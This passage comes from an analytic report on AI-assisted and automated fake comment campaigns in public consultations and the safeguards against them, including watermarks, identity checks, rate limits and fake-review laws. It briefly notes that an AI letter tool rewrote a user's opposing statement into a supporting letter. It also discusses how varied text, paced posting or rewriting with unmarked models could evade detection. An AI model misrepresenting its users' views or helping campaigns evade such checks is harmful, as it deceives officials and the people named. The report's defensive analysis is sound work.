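
The department has not disclosed its exact methods, but several clues did not depend on how the responses were written. The department said that the fraudulent data did not follow the path people take when they fill in the form by hand. The same responses also often appeared many times and arrived at high speed from a few internet addresses.

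Press coverage made the episode seem more relevant to the dispute over language models than it was. The Guardian attributed the responses to AI bots and described them as probably the first coordinated attempt to use AI against UK health policy. Maani and Gilmore did not say what technology produced the responses, and a short script that ticks three boxes would have been enough. They also could not identify who sent the responses.

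The researchers also could not verify that the responses came from bots. The department refused to release the technical data, citing legal exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and gave them only a summary table and a file of answers. The University of Bath's press release *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) credits the researchers with finding that bots generated 76% of the responses, but that figure came from the department.

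The study describes the flood as apparently the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. That is doubtful, because the Washington Examiner had reported the FDA's flood eight years before the study appeared. The University of Bath's narrower claim, that this is the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference, may well be right.

Maani and Gilmore calculated that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the valid respondents supported them. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question, supporters outnumbered opponents by about 16,500. Counting just 18% of the fake responses would then have made opinion look evenly split.

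To achieve that, the operator needed more internet addresses, a slower schedule and a script that went through the form as a person would. A random number generator could have varied the answers to the other questions, which might have helped too. A language model would have been useful only for filling in the free-text boxes. Maani told the Guardian that future campaigns may be harder to catch. One that left a plausible remark in every box would probably look more genuine, but only if the operator had already dealt with the technical traces.

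The department excluded the suspect responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead under a different government. An evenly split result might not have stopped it. Maani and Gilmore note that organised campaigns supplied 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging. The government later introduced plain packaging anyway.

### The counter on regulations.gov

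Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of comments displayed for a US federal proposal on Regulations.gov, the website through which federal agencies collect comments. The site asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. Anyone who ticked "yes" could enter a number up to 999,999, which the site added to the total displayed for that docket (the official file on a proposal).

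In July 2026, Chris Marcum and Abigail Haddad tested whether a single submission could inflate a docket's comment count, as described in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). They picked a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness, which had 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and stated that it represented 999,999 people or organisations. By the next day, the docket's total had risen to more than a million.

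Journalists had been relying on these totals. Many reported about 500,000 comments on a plan by the White House's Office of Management and Budget to change the rules for federal grants, and the American Institute of Physics gave the figure as 496,769. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that the office had posted only 164,654 by October. In July, Marcum and Haddad had guessed that the true number was probably close to the roughly 50,000 comments then online, which was much too low.

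The gap of about 332,000 may have an innocent explanation: the field existed for joint submissions, so a group could have entered the number of people who had signed a petition. Other gaps are harder to explain innocently. A maintenance order for one Airbus model shows 656,575 comments received and four posted, though such dockets usually attract only a handful of comments. A Copyright Office rule about royalty payments shows 91,510 received and none posted.

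Marcum and Haddad compared the two numbers for a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found them close in most cases. They also note that some agencies post a single letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which produces a large gap without any deception. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the field on 4 September 2026 and rewrote the description of the total six days later. It did not correct the old totals, so the test docket still shows more than a million submissions.

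A false comment total probably has little direct influence on a federal rule. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both read public comments in federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. But the few dockets that reach 100,000 comments can attract a lot of press coverage. An organiser who wanted such coverage did not need a thousand different letters as long as one entry in a form could add almost a million to the total.

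Removing the field could make text slightly more valuable. A commenter on the July post predicted that organisations will now tell their supporters to submit separate comments, because that is the only way left to raise the total. Fake campaigns have the same incentive. A million separate submissions need a million texts, though these could be identical if nobody looks beyond the total.

### Southern California's gas appliance rules

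The emails sent to Southern California's air quality agency are more relevant to varied text, because CiviClick, the company that delivered them, sells software for personalising letters. The agency had proposed rules that would have set sales targets for electric heaters and water heaters and charged fees on gas ones. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to organise opposition. The agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails before its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025.

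It is not certain that AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times, in the story carried by Government Technology, reported that an AI-powered platform had generated them. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, for the news site Canary Media, Takemura reported that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had since denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. The agency reached no firm conclusion about AI.

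Staff became suspicious partly because of the text. They looked at language patterns and at metadata, the technical information attached to each message, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted. More varied text might have hidden the language patterns, but the shared address would still have linked the messages sent from it. The email to Nastri contained a factual mistake that a proofreader could have caught.

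The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and received five replies, three of them denials. Even if those five people were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15% to 95%. They may also be unrepresentative, because people who discover a letter in their name have a strong reason to reply, while people who clicked "send" months earlier may have forgotten about it.

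Clevinger says real people sent the emails. He told the magazine Campaigns & Elections that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates and produced over 20,000 messages, or about one for every 25 people contacted. His account could be true of most of the emails even if others were unauthorised.

In mid-March 2026, Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun. On 18 March, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to open one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No investigation appears to have been announced since.

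The officials also asked about a campaign against air pollution rules in the San Francisco Bay Area, which used a platform called Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the campaign's emails were sent in people's names without their consent. Speak4 advertises AI tools too, but the group behind the campaign says that it did not use AI, according to a correction to a commentary in the Star-Telegram. If that is right, the Bay Area emails show that an organiser can misuse people's names without a language model.

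The Southern California campaign got the vote it wanted, so more varied text could not have improved the result. It is harder to say whether a less varied campaign would have lost. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", though consultants have an incentive to advertise their successes. But almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting were worried about cost, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action.

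Individual wording may have helped to decide a close vote if board members would have discounted a form letter, as congressional staff say they do. But 20,000 copies of one letter might have worked just as well if board members were impressed mainly by the number of emails. It is unclear from this case which is true, because no published account gives the share of emails that had their own wording. Anyone with access to the emails could at least measure how similar they were.

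The Los Angeles Times published its investigation eight months after the vote, so better concealment would have made little difference to the result. The board sent the proposals back to a committee and, as of March 2026, had not set a date to reconsider them.

### Philip Morris and the EU tobacco consultation

In 2026 the European Commission asked for views on its tobacco laws before drafting new ones. It received more than 80,000 responses in a month, whereas 97% of similar consultations get fewer than 1,000. The tobacco company Philip Morris International had put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a QR code that led to an online tool. People answered questions about whether they smoked, which products they used and what they thought about policy. The tool then used AI to write a response in the first person.

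Real people appear to have submitted these responses. The tool produced a text that users could send to the Commission, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. The company says users could edit the text first and decided for themselves whether to submit it. The Commission also requires people to sign up before they respond. Peter Beckett, who writes for the pro-vaping website Clearing the Air, calls this process laborious in *A story of two consultations*.

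Some news reports nevertheless described the responses as fake. The investigation behind those reports, by the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer, found a tool that steered its users, but no invented people or stolen names. Nobody seems to have contacted a sample of the senders, as the agency did in California, so a few responses could still be false.

NOS and Pointer analysed more than 65,000 responses from 15 countries with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and other statistical models. They judged that AI had very probably written 35% of the responses in full, and 71% of the 786 from the Netherlands, or about 558. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's* (2026) reports that they linked 370 to the Philip Morris tool with high confidence. The press also gave higher figures for the tool, including nine in ten Dutch-language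 responses, but that cannot be the share of all 786 if AI wrote only 71% of them.

Only six of the 370 responses supported tighter rules, but this is weak evidence that the tool steered users, because most people who scan a poster in a tobacco shop would probably oppose tighter rules anyway. The tool's design is better evidence. Eleven of the twelve "important aspects" that users could select led to arguments against stricter regulation. The tool also added points that users had not selected, such as the claim that alternatives to cigarettes are less harmful. The investigators found at least 50 cases of this, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), an article by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group.

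Philip Morris denies that it steered anyone. It said users "retained full control over their contributions at all times" and that it was using technology to help citizens take part (Torbidoni, 2026, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*). It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of people whose views they found inconvenient.

The company is right that a consultation can draw a large response without fake submissions. An earlier consultation on the same tobacco law drew more than 85,000 contributions, according to the European Commission's *Report on the public consultation on the possible revision* (2011), long before language models could have written them. Citizens sent 96% of the survey responses, but almost two thirds of all contributions came from Italy and Poland, and the Commission found it difficult to draw firm conclusions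 from them. A writer in The Critic similarly argued that the 18,480 responses to a 2025 tobacco tax consultation could be genuine, since the tax would affect tens of millions of people and 4.6 million had answered an EU consultation about daylight saving time.

In August 2026 the Dutch advertising watchdog ruled that the campaign was "strongly guiding" and broke the country's ban on tobacco advertising, according to TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026), published by an anti-smoking foundation. DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the watchdog noted that Philip Morris paid for and owned the text generator, and held that presenting the material as a call to join a consultation did not make it any less commercial. The ruling concerns advertising and does not decide whether the responses expressed their senders'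 views.

The AI tool seems to have made the responses harder to sort than those of earlier campaigns. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026), a University of Bath analysis of the 2025 tax consultation, identified several large groups of near-identical texts among 18,477 submissions. In the 2026 consultation, NOS and Pointer relied on an AI detector and statistical models. They attributed 370 Dutch responses to the tool and found nearly 190 others that AI had probably written. Those could have come from the same tool, a rival's campaign or people who asked a chatbot for help on their own.

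More varied text would have put more of the tool's responses in that uncertain group. The Commission could not then have discounted them without also discounting responses from citizens who had used AI to express views they already held. This is probably the clearest way variety could have helped an organiser in any of the five cases.

More varied text could not have hidden the campaign itself, because it publicly recruited strangers through shop posters. A group of Dutch doctors complained to the advertising watchdog on 5 June. On 11 June, members of the Dutch parliament named the tool in *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026) and stated that British American Tobacco was using a similar one. NOS and Pointer published their analysis of the responses more than two weeks later.

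The effect on EU policy is still unknown. According to DutchNews, the Commission condemned the alleged attempts to steer the consultation and said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. Beckett complains that the Commission's October 2026 summary covered a separate multiple-choice questionnaire, which had about 41,700 responses, and left out the 82,087 free-text responses. Officials may have given the free-text responses little weight, or they may only have treated the two exercises separately. The questionnaire also recorded a lot of opposition, which respondents could express without generating any text. In one question, 55.1% of respondents at least partly disagreed that measures to protect people from tobacco and nicotine benefit society, though Beckett argues that the question's design gave supporters of vaping no way to express their real view.

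### Consent, authorship and varied text

The table compares the cases, with the 2018 FDA docket included for reference.

| Consultation | What the campaign submitted | Names | Main clues | What more varied text could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Millions of comments from templates | Real people's and invented | Duplicates; people who had not commented | How easily analysts could sort the comments |
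| FDA vaping docket, 2018 | Comments with recurring phrases | Mostly anonymous | Phrases; four internet addresses | One of the two main clues |
| UK vaping, 2023 | Multiple-choice answers | Not disclosed | Form data; speed; few addresses | Nothing, as there was no text |
| Regulations.gov test, 2026 | One comment and a number | The testers' own submission | The testers published it | Nothing, as the number did the work |
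| Southern California, 2025 | Over 20,000 emails | Real people's, some apparently without consent | Language patterns; a shared sender address; denials | Possibly the language clue; the vote already went the campaign's way |
| EU tobacco, 2026 | AI-written responses in the first person | Real people's, apparently with consent | Shop posters; AI detection | How many responses officials could attribute to the tool |

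The UK flood and the counter test needed no varied text because they only had to raise a total. An organiser who only wants a large number will choose the easiest way to produce it, which is rarely writing. Varied text becomes useful once someone reads the responses, compares them or sets duplicates aside.

In California, the main unresolved question is whether the people named on the emails agreed to send them. Making AI text more varied cannot secure their consent, and an agency can check for it by asking them, though with so few replies the answer may be of little use. In the EU case, the senders seem to have consented, but it is unclear whether the text expressed what they thought or what the company wanted them to say.

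In 2026, the American writer Rachel Antell typed a statement opposing a merger between Paramount and Warner Bros. into an AI letter tool run by a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities. The tool replaced it with a letter in favour (Antell, 2026, *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*). A spokesperson for the group said that this should not have happened and that thousands of real Californians had taken part in the campaign. Someone who sent such a letter without reading it would have been a real and willing participant, but would have been recorded as supporting a merger they opposed.

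To detect this problem, an official would have to ask people whether they agree with what their response says, and perhaps which of its arguments are their own. Asking only whether they sent it would not be enough. If each signer sends a different letter, the official may mistake the organiser's arguments for the signers' own reasons and give them more weight than the signers would.

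## Platform rules, law and checks on who is speaking

One way to check who is speaking is to ask people whether a response sent in their name reflects their views. This tests the sender, so it works however skilfully the response is worded. Safeguards that examine the text are more vulnerable to methods that vary the wording. The largest recent legal change, a European duty to mark AI output, is partly a text-based safeguard.

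### Rules for the companies that supply the text

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers forbid customers to run covert influence campaigns. They train their models to refuse some requests, and they ban accounts that break the rules. The rules depend on what the customer is doing, so a campaign breaks them whether its comments are varied or identical. Variety is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, since a novelist or market researcher might ask for 50 distinct voices. A developer usually needs to find the text online before it can tell a covert campaign from legitimate use.

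Bans have had limited effects on campaigns already running. The accounts in "Nine–emdash Line" kept posting after OpenAI banned their operators, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. A banned operator can switch to an open model the same day. The investigation behind a ban may disrupt a campaign more than the ban itself, because a platform can use the findings to look for the campaign's accounts.

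### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when companies must disclose AI use, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That extension, which has now ended, covered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (Jonniaux, *AI Act*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

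The table applies the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) to situations that could arise in a fake comment campaign. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Situation | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| A company offers a chatbot that can write comments | Mark the output so that software can recognise it, and provide a way to detect the mark |
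| An AI agent replies to people on a social network by itself | The agent's developer must design it to disclose that it is AI and whom it acts for |
| A lobbying firm publishes AI-written text on a public issue | Label the text, unless a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |
| A private individual posts AI-written comments, unpaid | None for the individual, but the chatbot's developer still has to mark the text |
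| A developer releases a model but not a finished system | None, though the Commission encourages marking |

The duty on agents would apply to the automated personas that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predicted. An operator who obeyed it would no longer have a fake crowd, so the duty helps only if authorities can find those who disobey. It may have more effect on companies that openly sell such software in the EU. The duty covers only direct interaction, so an operator whose staff paste in comments by hand does not have to disclose anything under this part of the law.

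The labelling duty could cover those pasted comments, because the Commission counts opinions about politics, public health or the environment as text that informs the public. On a plain reading, a firm that posts fake objections to a new fee should label them, although the Commission's examples are articles, reports and official warnings. The firm could hardly rely on the exemption for reviewed text, because the Commission expects the name and contact details of whoever is responsible to be public.

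More varied text does not change any of these duties. It could affect how well the marks work, which depends on the text's length and word choice.

### Watermarks on short comments

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet the marking duty. It is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that following it is an adequate way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

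Plain text cannot carry a hidden label the way an image file can, so the code relies on watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. It exempts "very short text" but requires companies to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though the mark may be less reliable than in a very long document. A 30-word comment is about 40 tokens, so most comments on social platforms probably fall outside the requirement. A full-page letter to an agency would be long enough to require a watermark.

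Campaigns that generate comments in batches may be easier to catch. An organiser who asks for 50 comments of 40 tokens each in one request gets 2,000 tokens, which is enough to require a watermark. If the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 55%, the batch would contain about 1,100 of them, compared with the 1,000 expected by chance, a difference of about 4.5 standard deviations.

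An investigator could therefore recognise the batch after the organiser had split it up, provided the company's detector can combine texts and the investigator picks the right comments. If half of the 2,000 tokens came from human comments, the excess would fall to about 2.2 standard deviations, which is much weaker evidence. Rewriting the comments with an unmarked model would help the organiser avoid recognition, but varying the arguments would not.

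The code should make it harder to evade watermark checks by mixing models, because its signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service. They must also measure how detection accuracy changes with the length and diversity of the text, and how well the marks survive paraphrasing and translation. Those measurements could show whether prompts that increase variety weaken a watermark, if companies include such prompts in their tests.

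Companies may restrict the detectors that look for the marks in plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead. Bontcheva and colleagues do not name volunteer forum moderators among these groups, though moderators may well be the first to see a fake crowd.

A mark also shows only that a model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic signed the code and began watermarking Claude's output worldwide. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark also appears in text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. An agency that rejected every marked comment would also reject comments from residents who had only asked Claude to correct their grammar.

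It is too early to know whether the duty reduces fake comments. It will probably catch careless operators who use a large company's chatbot and post long texts unchanged. Operators who run an open model without a watermark will escape it, whether or not their text is varied.

### Checking that commenters are real people

Platforms have started to ask for more evidence that a person is behind an account. After the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in May 2025 that the company would use outside services to check that some users were human, without learning their names. In March 2026 Reddit announced labels for accounts that openly use automation, and human checks for accounts that behave suspiciously. But since June 2025 Reddit has let users hide past posts from their profiles, which makes it harder for other members to notice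 that an account has told several different life stories.

In November 2025, X added a panel that shows the country an account appears to be based in. This can expose someone who poses as an Ohio voter while posting from another continent. Varying the text can't change the country shown, although routing the connection through another country sometimes can.

A "verified" badge may not mean that a platform has checked who runs the account. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly because anyone could pay for the badge without X meaningfully checking who they were. Even a genuine check that a user is human may not stop one person from running many accounts. Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint proves that somebody is there, but the same person can do it again for the next account.

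Proof-of-personhood schemes try to limit each person to one account. In a 2024 paper, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would work roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have a credential.
2. The person receives a digital credential and keeps it on their own device.
3. When they join a website, the device uses the credential to create a pseudonym for that site and proves that the credential is valid without revealing which one it is.
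4. If they try to join again, the device produces the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse a second account. Other sites see different pseudonyms and cannot link them.

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offers a commercial version that scans people's irises to check that they have not signed up before.

These schemes would make fake accounts much more expensive. Phone verification for 1,000 fake accounts costs $260 at the average US price in the Cambridge index. Paying 1,000 real people $20 each to lend their credentials would cost $20,000, though the $20 is a guess and people in poorer countries might accept far less. More varied text would not reduce that cost.

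There is little direct evidence on how well identity checks prevent astroturfing. Fake accounts cost more in Japan and Australia, where SIM buyers have to show photo ID, but that does not show that there are fewer of them. South Korea took a broader approach in 2007 and began requiring large websites to verify the identities of people who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two Korean sites. The country's Constitutional Court struck the requirement down the next year, partly because it saw no clear sign that illegal posts had declined. The law was meant to curb abusive posts more than fake crowds, so the case is only indirect evidence about astroturfing, but it shows how much identity checks can harm privacy.

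Identity checks can also silence people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who criticises their company's plans. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A scheme that gives people a separate pseudonym on each site protects them better than a real-name rule does, but they still have to trust the issuer.

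Stricter identity checks would give organisers more reason to recruit real supporters and write their comments for them. Varied text probably matters more in such campaigns than in networks of fake accounts. A personhood credential would not have affected the responses to the EU tobacco consultation, because real people appear to have sent them.

### Limits on coordinated posting

Platform rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term Meta popularised, forbid using networks of fake accounts to mislead others about who is behind a campaign. Like YouTube's rules on fake engagement, they prohibit the deception itself, so a network breaks them even if no two of its posts are alike.

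Varied text can still hide a network from a platform that looks mainly for near-copies, and carefully scheduled posts can defeat timing checks. A platform is therefore safer if it combines several signals.

Rate limits do not depend on the text. If a platform allows each account five comments a day, an organiser who wants to post 10,000 comments in one day needs 2,000 accounts. These cost $520 at the US verification price, but spreading the comments over ten days cuts that to $52. A limit is therefore most useful just before a deadline or while a news story is still attracting readers. It also restricts genuine users who comment a lot.

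Limits on internet addresses have had mixed results. The Medicaid consultation site blocked Weiss's program too late to keep fake comments from becoming the majority. A limit of ten comments per address would have required Weiss to use about 100 addresses to submit the 1,001 comments, but it could also have blocked people who share a connection at a library or university.

### Laws against fake reviews

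Lawmakers have gone further against fake reviews than against fake political comments. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has barred businesses from writing, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who do not exist, who never used the product or who misrepresent their experience. The rule also bans buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot followers, for commercial purposes. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

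In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It defines them as reviews presented as reflecting a person's genuine experience when they do not. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to keep fake ones off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

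Both laws prohibit fake reviews, however they are worded. A restaurant owner who invents 40 customers breaks the law whether their reviews are identical or entirely different. A real customer can legally use a chatbot to describe a real meal, as long as the description is true.

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a feature that produced detailed reviews with little input from the user, and obtained an order that barred the company from selling such a service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set the order aside and argued that the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal. By that reasoning, a method for varying text would also be lawful, and only people who used it to write reviews from invented customers would be at legal risk.

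Early enforcement was largely warnings and promises. In December 2025, the FTC sent letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule. The CMA obtained commitments from Google and Amazon in 2025 to act against businesses and reviewers involved in fake reviews, though it had opened those cases under older law. These steps do not show whether the number of fake reviews has fallen. Varied text may make violations harder to find, but it does not change purchase records or payments to sellers of reviews, which investigators can also use.

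The same test is harder to apply to politics. A shop can check whether a reviewer bought the product, but people can oppose a fee without having bought anything. The only parts of the test that still apply are whether the person exists and whether they agreed to speak. Few laws apply that test to political comments. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to use undisclosed bots to mislead others about a sale or an election vote, but the law does not mention comments to an agency.

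### Changing how officials use comments

Public agencies can also make fake comments less valuable by considering the substance of comments and not the number, as US agencies are already supposed to do by law. But the pressure to summarise comments by counting them is growing. According to Marcum and Paine, Regulations.gov published an average of about 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of these comments concern a small number of proposals.

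If officials answer each distinct argument once, a campaign gains nothing from paraphrases but can still gain from new arguments. Suppose 20,000 letters contain 12 distinct arguments. Software that groups the letters by meaning leaves officials with 12 points to answer, and another 20,000 letters repeating those points make little difference to the total. If a model adds 60 weak but distinct arguments, officials have 72 points to read and consider, even if they can reject most of them quickly.

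This approach suits technical rules better than decisions by elected or appointed boards, whose members may reasonably want to know how many residents object. Agencies could stop publishing a headline count, or publish it alongside the number of confirmed senders. A confirmed count would give genuine campaigns credit for their supporters, while ignoring numbers would lose some information about public opinion.

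Asking a sample of senders whether they sent the messages works however varied the text is, but only if enough of them reply. Southern California's air quality agency got only five replies from the 172 people it contacted, too few to show how common unauthorised emails were. If 100 people had replied and 60 had denied sending an email, between 35% and 77% of the 172 emails would have been unauthorised, depending on how many of the other 72 people had sent theirs. Contacting people within days, by phone as well as email, would probably help more than contacting a larger number of them months later.

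A sample can reveal a problem even if it cannot measure the problem's size precisely. If a tenth of the names on a set of comments are unauthorised and an agency reaches 30 randomly chosen people, the chance that at least one of them denies sending a comment is about 96%. One denial gives the agency a reason to check more comments, but does not justify throwing out the rest.

Agencies could also confirm every comment when it arrives by emailing the sender a link to click. This would stop an organiser from using strangers' real email addresses, but not from creating new addresses in their names. Planning Magazine reports that the Southern California agency is considering human verification for all submissions. In the same article, Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online commenting, warns that people may stay away if they fear a data leak, and suggests asking only for something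 small, such as a ZIP code. A ZIP code reveals little about a commenter, but an organiser can look one up in seconds. Nader Afzalan, a planning technology specialist, suggests verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. This would hide their identities from their neighbours, but a leak at the agency could still expose them.

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, recommended that agencies consider software that finds identical and nearly identical comments, and that they let people report comments falsely submitted in their names. More varied text makes the software less effective but doesn't stop people from reporting false submissions. In April 2026 ACUS began looking for consultants for a new project on processing comments, intended to lead to a formal recommendation, according to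 Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October it asked the public how agencies should handle comments on proposed rules.

California's Senate Bill 1159, which State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026, proposed to let public agencies ignore feedback generated by AI. It would specify in the laws on open meetings and public records that a "member of the public" does not include an AI system. That would settle the status of a bot that openly comments as a bot, but astroturfers pass AI comments off as people's, so an agency would still have to work out which comments AI had generated. More varied text could make that harder. The agency would also have to decide how to treat comments that residents write with AI. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that uses AI to help people object to housing projects.

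SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio's regulators have done little about apparently fake comments against renewable energy, some submitted under the names of people who had not authorised them or did not exist. An organiser has little need for better text where nobody checks the names on comments.

### What diversity researchers can do at release

Before publishing a method for varying text, researchers could compare it with a plain prompt and a list of arguments, without using any fake accounts. They could generate 1,000 objections to an invented fee each way, mix each set with genuine objections to a similar proposal, and run detectors that look for shared wording, shared meaning and watermarks. They should set each detector to flag the same small share of genuine comments so that the results are comparable.

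Suppose a detector finds 60% of the plain comments, 35% of those from the list and 33% of those from the new method. The new method would then add almost nothing to what an operator can already do with a list, which would support Ahmed and colleagues. If the detector found only 10% of the comments from the new method, that would support Tripto and colleagues.

Researchers can also apply their method to an open model with a published watermark and check whether it strengthens or weakens the watermark. They should test groups of comments as well as single ones.

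Companies already face some pressure to back up claims about marginal risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed clauses that let a developer consider releasing unsafe models if a competitor has done so. The office told companies that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. Nobody holds university groups to that standard, but a group that says existing models already make fake comments easy could at least name the models and prompts it means and compare its method with them.

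Researchers also have to decide what to release. Withholding a prompting method probably achieves little, since operators can discover similar prompts. There is more reason to withhold a model trained on hundreds of thousands of real comments, because it takes more work to reproduce and because fine-tuned models were far harder to detect than ordinary ones in the tests in *When Detection Fails*. A group could publish its results and a sample of the output for training detectors, and share the model only with researchers who ask for it.

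Withholding a model offers limited protection if a weaker one is good enough. Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2 to flood the Medicaid consultation in October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the largest version because of concerns about misuse.
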